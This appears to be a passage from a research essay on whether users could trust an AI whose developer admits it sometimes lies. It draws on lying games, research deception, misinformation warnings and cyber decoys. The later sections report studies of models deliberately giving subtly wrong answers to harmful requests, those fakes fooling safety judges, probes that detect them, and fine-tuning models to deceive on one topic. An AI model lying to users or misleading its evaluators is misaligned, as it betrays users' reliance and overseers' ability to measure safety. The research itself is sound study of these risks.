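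Receivers in Cai and Wang's experiment relied on messages more than the theory predicts, which is reasonable if senders were also more honest than it predicts. Average payoffs were very close to the prediction for both senders and receivers, so the extra trust did little harm on average. To show that receivers were too trusting, an experimenter has to compare their beliefs with how often their own senders lied.

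Conscience may explain less of this honesty than it seems to. In *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) had teams make the decisions and compared each team's messages with its beliefs about the other side. The vast majority of strategic truth-telling about private information was also the best response to those beliefs, so many senders may have told the truth because they expected to gain from it.

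People who want to mislead often avoid a plain lie. In *Deceptive Communication*, senders could lie, claim ignorance, tell part of the truth or stay silent. Senders preferred evasion to direct lies, especially when they could tell part of the truth, because they did not want to deceive others or to look deceptive. Receivers were highly sensitive to the wording. Such evasion is the closest human equivalent of silent degradation, and an experiment that counts only false statements would miss it.

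### Four true statements and then a lie

Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment, mentioned earlier for how often senders told the truth to be believed later, comes closest to testing a known rate of lying. They ran it between 2007 and 2019 with 417 people, mostly Paris undergraduates.

Each receiver got twenty messages in a row from the same sender. Every message stated whether a hidden number was 0 or 1, and the number was equally likely to be either. The receiver then chose any value from 0 to 1, and earned more the closer it was to the hidden number. The payment rule made it best for receivers to choose their honest estimate of the probability that the number was 1. A receiver who chose 0.7 after the message "1" therefore thought there was a 30% chance that the message was false. This measures belief much more finely than a choice of whether to follow the message.

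In the main version, one sender in five was a machine that always told the truth. The others were people who earned more the further the receiver was from the truth. The fifth message counted five times as much as any other for both sides. After each message, the receiver learned whether it had been true.

The instructions told receivers about the machines and said that human senders lied in half of their messages on average, but receivers did not know when the lies would come. To ensure this rate, the experimenters gave each human sender a stock of 9, 10 or 11 false messages to use up over their twenty messages.

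About 28% of the human senders told the truth four times and then lied in the fifth message, twice the 14% that the standard equilibrium predicts. They earned an average of 361 points over the first five messages, compared with 292 for those who lied sooner.

By then, about 42 in every 100 receivers had seen four true messages and no false ones. Roughly 20 of the 42 were paired with a machine and 22 with a person, and nearly all of those people were about to lie. The fifth message was therefore about as likely to be false as true. Receivers on average gave it only a 29% chance of being false, slightly less than the 33% they had given the first message.

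At other times, receivers who had not yet seen a lie were too suspicious. Their estimate of the chance of a lie fell to 11% by the ninth message and then stayed around 7.5%. It never went below 6%, even after 18 true messages, although no human sender had enough true messages to reach 18. Once receivers had caught a lie, they gave later messages a 47.5% chance of being false, close to the correct 50%.

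Ettinger and Jehiel attribute the misplaced trust to a simple mistake. Many receivers seem to have applied the average lying rate of 50% to every message a human sent. If so, only 5 of the 80 humans in every 100 senders would get through four messages without lying. Someone who had seen four true messages would then think the sender was four times as likely to be a machine as a human, and would expect a lie in the fifth only 10% of the time. The arithmetic is correct, but receivers who reasoned this way overlooked that a liar can gain trust by telling the truth first.

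Of the receivers who had seen no lie by then, 57% kept the same level of trust or grew more trusting with each message through the fifth. Another 24% did so for four messages and then became more cautious. The cautious group could expect to earn about 13% more over the five messages.

The experimenters also varied the game.

| Version | Human senders who told four truths and then lied | Equilibrium prediction | Receivers who turned cautious at the fifth message |
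|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 28% | 14% | 24% |
| One sender in ten is a machine | 25% | 7.5% | 25% |
| Fifth message counts ten times as much | 19% | 18% | 30% |
| Receivers know how senders earn money | 19% | 14% | 25% |
| Game ends after the fifth message | 5% | 14% | 18% |

Ettinger and Jehiel acknowledge that their explanation does not easily account for the last row. Senders in the short game had the same reason to wait but seem to have lied more or less at random.

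Knowing how senders earned money made little difference at first. In the first two rounds of that version, the senders who waited did much better than the rest, but from the third round on they had no clear advantage. Being deceived made receivers more cautious. In the last two rounds, 60% of receivers who had already met a sender who waited turned cautious at the fifth message, compared with 17% of those who had not. In the main version, where receivers did not know how senders earned money, the figures were 30% and 3%. The groups were small, but the pattern makes sense because someone who knows what a liar wants can work out when the next lie is likely.

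A published average rate of lying could mislead an AI's users in the same way. If the AI lies in 2% of its answers but only about toxic compounds, someone who applies the 2% to every question will trust answers about tax forms slightly too little and answers about toxic compounds far too much. Telling users what the AI lies about, or at least why, would help them more than a precise overall rate.

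### A public rule that binds only some of the time

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) tested whether people give a stated rule more weight when it is more likely to bind. Their game resembles the one with the prosecutor and the judge. A computer draws a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red.

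Before the draw, the sender sets a public rule, such as "always report a red ball as red, and report half of the blue balls as red too". The sender then sees the ball and can privately revise the rule for that colour. The computer applies the public rule with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the group, and otherwise applies the private revision. Both players know this probability, which corresponds to *k*, the chance that a developer follows its published rule. The receiver sees the public rule and the message but not the revision.

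In half of the groups, senders could say anything. In the others, they could stay silent but could not name the wrong colour. The 384 participants, New York University undergraduates, each played 25 rounds with changing partners and learned the outcome after every round. The results below, from the last ten rounds, show how closely the guesses of a receiver who reasoned perfectly would have matched the balls, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (always right).

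| Chance that the public rule applies | Lies allowed: predicted | Lies allowed: observed | Only silence allowed: predicted | Only silence allowed: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Where lies were possible, messages were much more informative when the rule was likely to apply, as the theory predicts. When the public rule implied that a ball reported as red probably was red, receivers guessed red significantly more often if the rule always applied than if it applied only 20% of the time. In the 20% groups, the content of the rule hardly affected receivers' guesses. They were right to ignore it, because senders who could revise a message nearly always said "red".

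People can discount a promise according to how likely it is to be kept, at least when they are told the odds. They are less good at using the information that remains. When the rule always applied and lies were allowed, receivers' guesses matched the balls at a level of 0.22, compared with 0.34 for a perfect reasoner. Most receivers seem to have had a personal cut-off for guessing red, and the cut-offs varied. Some guessed red when the evidence was too weak, and others did not guess red even when it was strong enough.

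These differences also make the loss of credibility more gradual than in the prosecutor's example, where one false report too many makes the judge acquit everyone. A sender who lied slightly too often to real receivers would lose only some of them. Fréchette and colleagues estimate that a sender facing these receivers would do best by reporting about 37% of blue balls as red, a more honest rule than the theoretical optimum of 50%.

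Many senders gained little from the public rule. In the 80% groups where lies were allowed, 30% of senders' choices amounted to announcing that they would say "red" whatever the ball, and then doing so. Fréchette and colleagues call this *commitment blindness* because these senders behaved as if no rule could bind them. Another 46% of choices were close to the theory, with senders announcing a fairly honest rule and then privately changing it to "red" whenever they could.

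If a public rule always applies, the theory predicts that messages will carry the same amount of information whether senders may lie or may only stay silent. In the laboratory, messages carried more than twice as much information when senders could stay silent but not lie (0.77 compared with 0.34). A developer that forbids its AI to lie but lets it decline to answer may therefore keep users better informed than the theory suggests. The comparison is loose, because these senders wanted a particular guess whatever the truth, whereas a developer usually wants the user to get the right answer.

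It is also unclear which row an AI belongs in. *Truthful AI Advisors* argues that language models write their answers after seeing the question and cannot commit to a message policy that outsiders have verified. If so, users without an audit would be near the top row, and they don't know the percentage.

### When the adviser is an AI

The strongest recent experiments with AI advisers let people discover the lying rate. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked participants 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and could change their answers. GPT-4.5 argued for whichever answer the experimenters had assigned to it. The experimenters warned participants that "the advisor may not always be correct" but did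 not say how often it would be wrong.

On the first four questions, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the first experiment, with 123 students, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the AI always disagreed with the participant. It persuaded 95% of those it had always advised correctly, 80% of those it had advised correctly half the time and 61% of those it had always misled. The researchers calculated that about 40% of participants would have switched by chance.

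The 61% is surprising because, with two options, an adviser that has been wrong four times out of four is useful only if people do the opposite of what it recommends. But participants had also felt least sure of themselves on this question, and unsure people are easy to sway. On the fourth question, where they had been confident, participants sided with the AI that had always misled them in only 35% of their disagreements with it.

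When people did not learn the correct answers, the AI's record made no reliable difference to whether they followed its advice. Across the four experiments, they followed an accurate AI 38% of the time and an inaccurate one 48% of the time. When they did learn the correct answers, the figures were 67% and 21%. The wording of the advice did not reveal the lies either. On the fifth question of the first experiment, the AI was at least as persuasive when it argued for a false answer as when it argued for a true one.

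Jones and colleagues also asked participants why the AI had been wrong. Participants it had always misled rated both accidental error and deliberate instruction as likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale. The other groups could not tell the two explanations apart either. The chemist who finds that an answer was wrong is in the same position, except that she may have seen only one wrong answer, while the participants who were always misled had just seen four in a row.

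In the fourth experiment, which compared AI and human advisers, participants followed the AI 83% of the time and the humans 65%. A good record also raised trust in the AI more than in people. An AI that is nearly always right could therefore build up more trust than a human adviser with the same record, and a rare lie could do more damage. Across the experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. Economists' games usually exclude flattery by limiting the sender's message to a colour or a number.

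### Why a rare lie is harder to judge

Across these games, people who know that advisers may lie sometimes discount the advice too little and sometimes too much. They discount it fairly well when an experimenter tells them how likely a rule is to bind the adviser, or when they have just caught a liar. They trust too much when lies are concentrated where the stakes are highest, and when nobody tells them afterwards what was true. They trust slightly too little during long runs of true messages.

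The lying rates in these games are also far higher than a developer would be likely to permit. In Ettinger and Jehiel's main version, 40% of all messages were false. Ignoring lies that frequent is a serious mistake, and it shows up clearly in the data. If an AI lied in 2% of its answers, ignoring the lies would put a user's estimate of its credibility off by only two percentage points, which these experiments could hardly detect. The larger danger may be overestimating the rate, as when someone hears that an AI "sometimes lies" and imagines a rate of 20%. Games that announce the rate, or let players learn it over repeated rounds, cannot show how people guess it when nobody has told them.

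The stakes also differ. A receiver who earns $2 for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one should act on any probability above 50%, so her trust can fall a good deal before she changes her mind. Fréchette and colleagues also ran a version in which receivers needed to be 75% sure, and the results still fitted the theory. A chemist with a tank of toxic rinse water may need to be 94% sure, and a small error in her estimate could then reverse her decision.

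Each of these games also has only one kind of question, except in Jones and colleagues' experiments, which have several kinds but an adviser whose honesty does not depend on the subject. The games therefore cannot show whether someone who learns of lies about toxic compounds would also stop believing answers about tax. Dishonest senders target every receiver they meet rather than selected ones, so the games have no equivalent of an honest user whom the AI suspects by mistake.

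Finally, most receivers in these games have to act, whereas the chemist can leave the tank full for a week or telephone a colleague. A user who doubts an AI would often do best to reach no conclusion, but people may do this less often than they should. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that participants who saw an AI's advice were less willing to admit that they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they earned money for accuracy.

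## Experiments that warn people they may be deceived

In the paid lying games, lies were common and players knew that some advisers were out to mislead them. A developer with a deception policy would instead be a normally honest source that admits to some exceptions. Researchers who study people have been in that position for decades, since they sometimes deceive their volunteers. Several have measured how volunteers who know this behave afterwards. Other researchers have warned readers about false news, or told professional hackers that a network uses deception.

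### Volunteers who find out that a researcher lied

Economists who run experiments have a rule against deceiving participants, and economics journals enforce it. The rule is partly ethical, but *What is considered deception in experimental economics?* explains that economists also fear that people who have taken part in one deceptive experiment may not believe the researcher in the next. Psychologists have no such ban, partly because it is hard to study obedience or conformity in people who know that is what is being studied. The dispute has led both sides to test how people behave after an experimenter admits to having lied to them once.

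Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008), in *To deceive or not to deceive*, ran a direct test at the University of California, Berkeley. In the first stage, 261 people played a game in which one player could give some or all of $20 to a partner. The researchers tripled the gift, and the partner could return any amount of it. The researchers told 129 of the players that their partner was a person, when it was a computer that imitated human play. These players learned the truth while they waited to be paid. Two to three weeks later, a researcher with a different name invited all 261 people to a new experiment.

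Of the deceived group, 51% came back, compared with 58% of those who weren't deceived, a gap that could easily be chance. The lie seems to have mattered more to people who had also been unlucky. A random draw decided which round of the game paid out, and the last round tended to pay least. Among people paid for that round, 40% of the deceived returned, compared with 62% of those who weren't deceived. Among people paid for other rounds, the deceived and the undeceived returned at almost the same rate.

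Jamison and colleagues suggest that the unlucky players may have suspected the researchers of lying again by deliberately picking the worst round. The chemist's suspicion of a lie rises similarly when she finds a wrong answer. The result is fragile, though, because they compared many subgroups. The only difference in return rates that remained statistically significant after a correction for this was among women, with 43% of deceived women returning compared with 66% of other women.

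People who did return played three new games. Given $20 to share with a stranger, the deceived kept $14.92 on average and the others kept $14.58. The two groups also betrayed their partners about equally often in a prisoner's dilemma. They differed in a series of choices between gambles, where 14% of the deceived and 3% of the others contradicted themselves. Jamison and colleagues think that some deceived participants had stopped taking the research seriously. The original lie was about partners and the gambles didn't involve any, so distrust may have spread to a new subject. But only nine of the deceived and two of the others contradicted themselves, and because only 55% of participants returned, the difference may partly reflect who chose to come back.

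Later experiments mostly found smaller effects. Barrera and Simpson repeated the earlier experiment in *Much Ado About Deception* (2012) and lost only 8% of participants between the two stages. Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser (2022) note in *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior* that the repeat found no differences in behaviour. The Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive* summarises a study by Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch, who recruited more than 600 people, some from participant pools that allow deception and some from pools that ban it. The researchers didn't deceive anyone, but checked which participants suspected deception. People who had been deceived in past studies were no more suspicious than the rest, and suspicious people divided money much as trusting people did. The researchers calculated that suspicion was more than 30 times as likely to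 have no effect on behaviour as to have one.

Rahwan and colleagues ran two experiments, with 927 and 1,209 online workers. Participants reported the results of coin flips or a die roll. Some results paid more than others, and it was easy to cheat. Beforehand, the researchers told some participants the study's true purpose, which was to investigate honesty, and told others a false one. They told one group that the study was about "Juggling Clowns" to make them suspicious. That group did become suspicious, but cheated about as much as the others.

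These results are less reassuring for a developer than they look, because the participants could do little with their doubts. A die roll pays the same whatever the study is about, and somebody who suspects that her partner is a computer still has to decide how much money to keep. The chemist, by contrast, can telephone a colleague or switch to another AI. The nearest equivalent for the Berkeley participants was to stay away, and Jamison and colleagues found their clearest effect on that choice, though only among women.

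Suspicion matters more when an experiment works only on people who believe the lie. In a typical conformity experiment, several people who secretly work for the researcher give the same wrong answer, and the researcher watches whether the real participant goes along. Ortmann and Hertwig (2002), in *The Costs of Deception*, found 14 conformity studies that compared suspicious participants with trusting ones. The suspicious participants conformed less in ten of them, usually by a medium or large amount, and did not conform more in any. The chemist's case is closer to these studies than to the die roll, because what she does with the tank depends entirely on whether she believes the figure.

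The same review also comes closest to recording how a whole population learns about a practice of deception. Until the mid-1960s, about one in ten participants in conformity studies reported being suspicious. Between 1967 and 1973, 40% to 60% did. Meanwhile, the share of studies in a leading social psychology journal that used deception rose from 16% in 1961 to 47% in 1971. Students may have become warier for other reasons too, but the rise in suspicion is consistent with their learning that deception had become more common.

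Genuine events can arouse the same suspicion. In a case MacCoun and Kerr described in 1987, a participant had a real epileptic seizure during an experiment, and three of the five others present doubted it was genuine. The most suspicious of them had started studying psychology in high school. Most users of an AI would likewise learn about its lies second-hand. Apart from this case, Ortmann and Hertwig found no studies of how such knowledge affects behaviour in experiments. Barrera and Simpson later tested it and again found no effect.

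### "May" and "will"

Ortmann and Hertwig reviewed eight studies whose participants had been warned or tipped off beforehand. Participants who heard that deception *would* happen, or who learned the experiment's true purpose, generally behaved differently from those who had heard nothing. Hearing only that deception *might* happen mostly made no difference.

Finney, who ran one of the eight studies, suggested that the weaker warning added nothing to what people already assumed. This explanation could also apply to AI users. A notice that an AI "may occasionally give inaccurate information for safety reasons" would hardly surprise someone who already expects it to make mistakes and partly suspects it of hiding things.

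A precise announcement could even raise credibility. Suppose the chemist assumes that the AI lies to people like her 5% of the time, which puts credibility at just over 90%. If the developer announces a rate of 2% and she believes it, her estimate rises to 93%. A colleague who had assumed complete honesty would also end up at 93%, down from 95%. Whether total trust rises or falls depends on what most users assumed before the announcement.

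People without experience of deception may have the most trust to lose. In Rahwan and colleagues' study, 31% of participants who had never knowingly been in a deceptive study expected that being in one would make them trust researchers less. Such predictions can be wrong, as a group of Canadian students showed.

### Patients who agree in advance to be misled

*Authorised deception* means telling people, before they agree to take part, that a study will mislead them about something, without telling them what. This closely resembles publishing a policy that permits deception without revealing what triggers it. Martin and Katz (2010), in *Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process*, tried authorised deception on 40 adults, mostly undergraduates, at York University in Toronto.

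The researchers put two creams on each person's forearm, applied painful heat and asked for pain ratings from 0 to 10. They described one cream as a new anaesthetic, but both were the same moisturiser. To make the fake anaesthetic convincing, they first tested it several times with the heat secretly turned down. In the final test, they used the same heat for both creams, so any difference in the ratings came from belief.

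Half of the participants had read in the consent form that the researchers had "intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study". They rated the pain 1.05 points lower with the fake anaesthetic than with the other cream, while participants without the warning rated it 1.40 points lower. The difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance. Of the 20 warned participants, 17 wondered what the false detail was. Only nine wondered whether the anaesthetic was real, compared with seven of the 20 who had no warning.

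With only 20 people in each group, the experiment can't show that the warning didn't weaken the placebo effect. Given how much the ratings varied, an experiment of this size would miss a halving of the effect about four times in five. Participants had also felt the cream "work" before the final test, which gave them a reason to believe in it despite the warning. People who have seen an AI be right many times have a similar reason to believe it.

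The warning also told participants that an independent ethics committee had checked the form's description of the main risks and benefits, so the lie would not concern their safety. A developer could make a similar promise to the person with the tax form, but not to the chemist, because its AI might give her a false figure for how long a toxic compound stays dangerous.

Gogtay, Kuyare and colleagues (2020), in *A randomized, controlled, equivalence study of authorized versus non-authorized deception*, tested this kind of warning on patients who had just had a wisdom tooth removed at a Mumbai hospital. They analysed results from 217 patients, who had all received the same painkiller. Each patient got a slip of paper describing the drug as "expensive" or "inexpensive". About half had signed a form that included the sentence "you will be deceived in some way".

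Pain scores did not differ significantly between warned and unwarned patients. The medians were 2 and 3 on a ten-point scale, a difference equal to the equivalence margin the researchers had set when planning the study. The surprising result was how many patients took an additional drug because the first wasn't enough.

| | Took the additional drug after the "inexpensive" label | Took the additional drug after the "expensive" label |
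|---|---|---|
| No warning | 30.0% | 34.5% |
| Warning | 30.4% | 12.5% |

The label made a significant difference only among the warned patients. Gogtay and colleagues suggest that these patients suspected the inexpensive drug would not work. But warned patients whose drug was labeled inexpensive took the additional drug about as often as unwarned patients did. The 12.5% is the unusual figure, and the researchers say they are unsure how to explain it.

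People who know that somebody is misleading them may look harder for clues, such as a price. A chemist who is similarly alert might give extra weight to an answer that sounded confident or cited a handbook, although a false answer can do both. The label's effect differed between warned and unwarned patients by 22 percentage points, but that difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance and may also be due to chance.

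### Warnings about false news

The patients learned that something was false, but not what. Warnings about false news can be this vague or point to a particular story, so researchers can compare the two.

For *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (2021), Clayton, Blair and colleagues recruited 2,994 Americans online in May 2017. Most of them rated the accuracy of nine political headlines, six false and three true, laid out as Facebook posts. Some first saw a general warning about misleading articles with advice on how to recognise them, modelled on one Facebook had used. Some saw "Disputed" or "Rated false" tags under false headlines. Others saw both the warning and the tags, or neither.

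A general warning and tags on individual headlines both modestly lowered belief in false headlines. The tags worked somewhat better than the warning, and "Rated false" worked better than "Disputed". People who saw the general warning also rated true headlines as less accurate. The tags had no measurable effect on untagged headlines, whether true or false.

We should expect a warning to reduce belief in true stories somewhat if it doesn't help people tell them from false ones. Suppose a reader gives a true headline an 80% chance of being true and a false one 40%. If a warning halves the odds she gives to every story, the false headline falls to 25%, but the true one also falls, to 67%. Her reasoning is correct given what she was told. Users who know that an AI lies in 2% of its answers, but not which ones, face the same problem on a smaller scale.

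A tag avoids this by identifying the false item. An AI could not do the same without revealing its lie, so its closest equivalent is to refuse openly to answer. Clayton and colleagues' comparison is therefore partly between a source that shows where its gaps are and one that admits only that it has some. People found other information more credible with the first.

Clayton and colleagues also mention earlier research suggesting that tags can make untagged false headlines more believable. Suppose 50 of 100 headlines are false and fact-checkers tag 20 of those. Of the 80 untagged headlines, 50 are true, so an untagged headline is 63% likely to be true, up from 50% before tagging. Readers then have more reason to believe the 30 false headlines that the fact-checkers missed. Clayton and colleagues did not find this effect, but if users believed a published limit on an AI's lies, a lie outside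 that limit would similarly be more convincing than if the developer had published nothing.

*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of warnings on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw posts on an imitation social media site, then judged several true and false claims. Depending on the group, the posts contained a fact-check, tips for spotting fake news, news coverage of misinformation, or none of these.

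Hoes and colleagues also designed a gentler version of each method. One fact-check emphasised the claim instead of blaming the politician who made it, one set of tips was about recognising bias, and one news report explained that most people see little misinformation. In the United States and Poland, almost all the methods lowered belief in false claims, but belief in true claims fell as well. The gentler versions did no better. The results in Hong Kong were similar in direction but not statistically significant.

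These fact-checks seem to contradict Clayton and colleagues' result, because they were specific warnings but still made people doubt true claims. The placement of the warnings most likely explains the difference. Each tag appeared directly under the headline it concerned, so readers could see that the next headline had none. The fact-check came first, as an example of what was circulating, and didn't help readers judge the claims that followed.

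If so, a narrow warning keeps distrust from spreading only when people can tell whether it applies to each item. A topic trigger would therefore confine distrust better than a suspicion trigger, as the models of published limits also suggest. None of these experiments tested a warning about a topic, so this is an inference from results on tags and fact-checks.

Some of the lost belief may also come from the design of such studies, including the balance of false and true items, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association. Two-thirds of Clayton and colleagues' headlines were false, so it was reasonable to become more sceptical of all of them. An AI whose answers are 95% correct would give users much less reason to become sceptical of all its answers.

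The same statement cites a more encouraging meta-analysis of *inoculation*, which teaches people beforehand how to recognise manipulation. It found that inoculation improves people's overall ability to tell true from false. The equivalent for the chemist would be learning in which direction the AI's lies mislead people, but the poisoner would learn this too.

Lost belief can also return quickly. When Hoes and colleagues surveyed their American participants again a week later, all the effects had disappeared. The methods had made people more doubtful about particular claims, but most had never affected trust in journalists, scientists or other institutions. The effect of a single news story about an AI's deception policy might fade as fast. This would be good for the person with the tax form, who had no reason to worry, but bad for the chemist, who needs to remember the policy every time she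 asks about a toxic compound.

### Intruders who know about the decoys

All of these warnings went to people whom nobody needed to stop from doing harm. People who plan to poison someone are unlikely to volunteer for an experiment, but computer security researchers can study a reasonable substitute for real attackers: penetration testers, the professionals whom companies hire to break into their networks. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter and colleagues, 2021) analyses an experiment in which more than 130 penetration testers attacked a test network.

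The experimenters separately varied whether the network contained decoy machines and whether they told the testers that it used deception. One of the four resulting groups was told about deception even though its network had no decoys. The group that had both decoys and a warning behaved most differently from the group that had neither.

So the deception was still useful when intruders had been told about it, contrary to what the simplest version of the babbling argument would predict. This fits the signaling models of decoys, in which knowing that decoys are common can be enough to deter an intruder.

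False instructions for making a poison might work like decoys, but the answer "six hours" protects people only if the poisoner believes it and gives up. If he doubts it, he can test the compound in a jug of water. The experiment therefore offers more support for deceiving bad actors about long procedures than about single facts.

Two other differences between testers and criminals call for caution. The testers had to work on one particular network, whereas a poisoner who distrusts one AI can consult a textbook or another model, so a warning might hinder the poisoner less. But a tester who attacks a decoy is only embarrassed, while a criminal may go to prison, so a warning might deter criminals more than it hinders professionals.

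One group was told about deception even though there were no decoys. A developer could similarly announce that its AI lies but never have it do so. The chemist would then receive no deliberately false figures, but she would still lose the use of true ones. If she needed 90% credibility and believed that the AI lied to specialists like her 10% of the time, she would stop using answers that were in fact 95% reliable.

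### What users would face that participants did not

Researchers who deceive people normally tell them the truth soon afterwards. Martin and Katz explained the cream at the end of the session, and Gogtay and colleagues explained the labels the next day. About 80% of the dental patients said they did not feel hurt, cheated or taken for granted, and more than 90% would have taken part in a similar study again. Gogtay and colleagues link this tolerance to the trust Indian patients tend to place in their doctors.

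An AI that lied to the chemist would never explain why, because the explanation would also reach the poisoner. If she discovered the lie, she could also resent that the AI had given her a false figure because it mistook her for a murderer. The patients had no such reason for resentment, since they got a false label only because the study's design required one.

The same studies provide some evidence on whether people want to be warned about deception. Of the dental patients who had no warning, 63% said afterwards that they would have preferred one, and 84% of those who were warned were glad of it. Among the Canadian students, 19 of the 20 who were warned were content to have been, but only three of the 20 who weren't warned wished they had been. Ten of the other 17 thought a warning would have made them suspicious and spoiled the results. The students who were warned were hardly more suspicious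 than those who weren't.

People may therefore prefer whichever arrangement they have experienced and misjudge how the alternative would affect them. They may also misjudge each other's views. In Rahwan and colleagues' second experiment, 78% of participants thought researchers should be allowed to give a false purpose for a study, but they guessed that only 54% of their fellow workers would agree. If a developer asked its users about a hypothetical lying policy, their answers could change once the policy was in force, and users who accepted it might still expect many others to object.

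The timing also differs, because each participant got one warning and then made a few judgements, usually within the hour, whereas the chemist would live with the policy for years. She might forget about it, as the American news readers seem to have done within a week, or each new question about a toxic compound might remind her of it. Experience with deception could also make her more careful. Rahwan and colleagues found that people who had encountered deception before spent nearly twice as long reading the researchers' closing explanation as people who had not, though still only 13 seconds.

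The experiment closest to the chemist's situation would involve telling users of a working AI that it lies about one topic, then asking how likely its answers are to be right on that topic and on others. If people's estimates typically varied by about 20 percentage points, and the true figures were 76% for toxic compounds and 95% for everything else, fewer than 20 people in each group would usually be enough to show whether users had grasped the difference. With the same variation, detecting a two-point drop in belief in answers about tax would take nearly 1,600 people in each group, more than three times as many as Clayton and colleagues had.

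## Tests of whether language models give false answers only where intended

A developer that publishes a limit on lying still has to build a model that keeps to it. Developers shape language models with examples and instructions, and models follow both imperfectly. An AI could tell the poisoner the truth by mistake, or give a false answer about a tax form when nobody intended it to. Researchers have found both kinds of failure, although few of them had honest users in mind.

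### Deliberately wrong answers to harmful requests

Some models already lie to people who ask for dangerous help, without any announced policy of doing so. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, found models that answered harmful requests with text that sounded dangerous but was subtly wrong or useless in practice.

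A wrong answer could also come from ignorance, so the researchers had each model state its choice before answering. According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, they told the model that it could not be honest, helpful and harmless all at once and had to give up one of the three. They gave it arguments and examples for faking an answer, for refusing and for giving real help. The model reasoned in a scratchpad, named its choice and then replied.

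Of the more than 80 models tested, many of the most advanced preferred to fake an answer. Grok-3 almost never did, while Grok-3-mini and Grok-4 did so often. The researchers found that the differences were not explained by the training method, the ability to reason or a general tendency to lie. More capable models lied more convincingly, but they were not reliably more willing to lie (the correlation was 0.21 across 41 models).

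These results don't show how often the models would lie to a real poisoner. The instructions presented faking as one of three legitimate options, and a model that faked an answer under them might refuse in ordinary use. But the variation within one family of models matters to users, because a chemist who had learned that Grok-3 almost never faked an answer would have been wrong to assume the same of Grok-4.

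### What the fake answers did to safety scores

Developers test a model's safety with *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get past its refusals. Another AI usually reads the replies and counts how many are harmful. Suppose a model receives 1,000 of these prompts, refuses 550, gives deliberately false answers to 400 and gives real help with 50. If the grading AI mistakes the false answers for real help, it reports that 45% of the attacks succeeded, when the true figure is 5%.

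To see whether judges would make this mistake, Panfilov and colleagues told models to produce harmful-sounding but deliberately flawed answers, removed outright refusals, and gave the rest to eight widely used judging systems. They report that the fakes fooled all eight, including two that were supposed to assess an answer's accuracy separately from the model's willingness to give it. According to Papernotes, the more capable the model, the more of its fakes the judges counted as successful attacks.

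This makes a second model look less useful to the chemist as a lie detector. The earlier example used a check assumed to reject 80% of wrong answers. A model that is accurate about the chemistry might reject that many, but one that only rates how competent an answer looks probably wouldn't.

The same failure is some evidence that lying could work against bad actors. The researchers ran an automated attack that keeps changing a prompt until a judge scores the reply as harmful. When the target model had instructions to fake its answers, the attack stopped too early because it couldn't distinguish fake answers from real help. It settled on prompts that the judge counted as successes, although 96% of the replies were fake by the researchers' own measure.

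It was a program, though, and it relied on a judge that reads text. A poisoner could check an answer more reliably by testing the compound in a jug of water. The researchers also warn that a developer could feel falsely secure, and that the lying could spread to other subjects.

### Detecting lies from inside the model

The researchers' own measure was a *linear probe*, a statistical classifier that uses the numbers a model computes internally while it produces an answer. They trained it on statements that models had made under instructions to be honest or dishonest about the same facts. Papernotes reports that, on three open-weight models of about 32 billion parameters, the probe flagged more than 99% of the fake answers to harmful requests and between 0.5% and 4.8% of replies to ordinary requests.

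Those two sets of replies differ in subject as well as honesty, so a probe that only reacted to dangerous topics could also have scored well. The researchers therefore rewrote mathematics problems, whose answers they could check, with harmful or harmless themes while keeping the structure the same. The probe did less well on these problems. On a scale where 1 means catching every lie with no false alarms, it scored above 0.75 for large models and failed for small ones. The researchers also pushed a model's internal state along the direction the probe had found. Pushing one way cut the rate of deliberate errors from about 52% to 5%, and pushing the other way raised it to 96%, so the probe had evidently found something that affects whether the model lies.

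An auditor could use such a probe to search for rare lies that a random check of 100 answers would probably miss. Suppose an AI lies once in 1,000 answers outside its published limit. If the probe performed as well as it did on the fake answers, the auditor could screen 10,000 answers, get about 60 to 490 alarms, and find nearly all ten lies by checking only those. But most alarms would be false, so an alarm alone wouldn't prove that the developer had broken its promise. The chemist can't run the probe on a closed model, and neither can an auditor unless the developer cooperates.

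### Training a model to lie about one subject

Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of a topic trigger, which they were studying as an attack. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, they trained models to mislead people about one subject and stay accurate about others.

The researchers wrote 1,500 short trivia questions with answers, 300 each on geography, history, science, music and films. In each of five versions of this set, the answers for one subject were wrong but plausible, such as the name of a different actor. They further trained four models on these sets, then asked each model 100 new questions per subject. They counted an answer as deceptive if it was wrong and the model had answered the same question correctly before this training.

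The last column below applies the results to the AI in the earlier examples, which is right 95% of the time when sincere.

| Model | False answers on the chosen subject | False answers on other subjects | Credibility on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65% | 3.0% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 92% | 4.6% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 4.9% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 45% | 4.4% | 90.8% |

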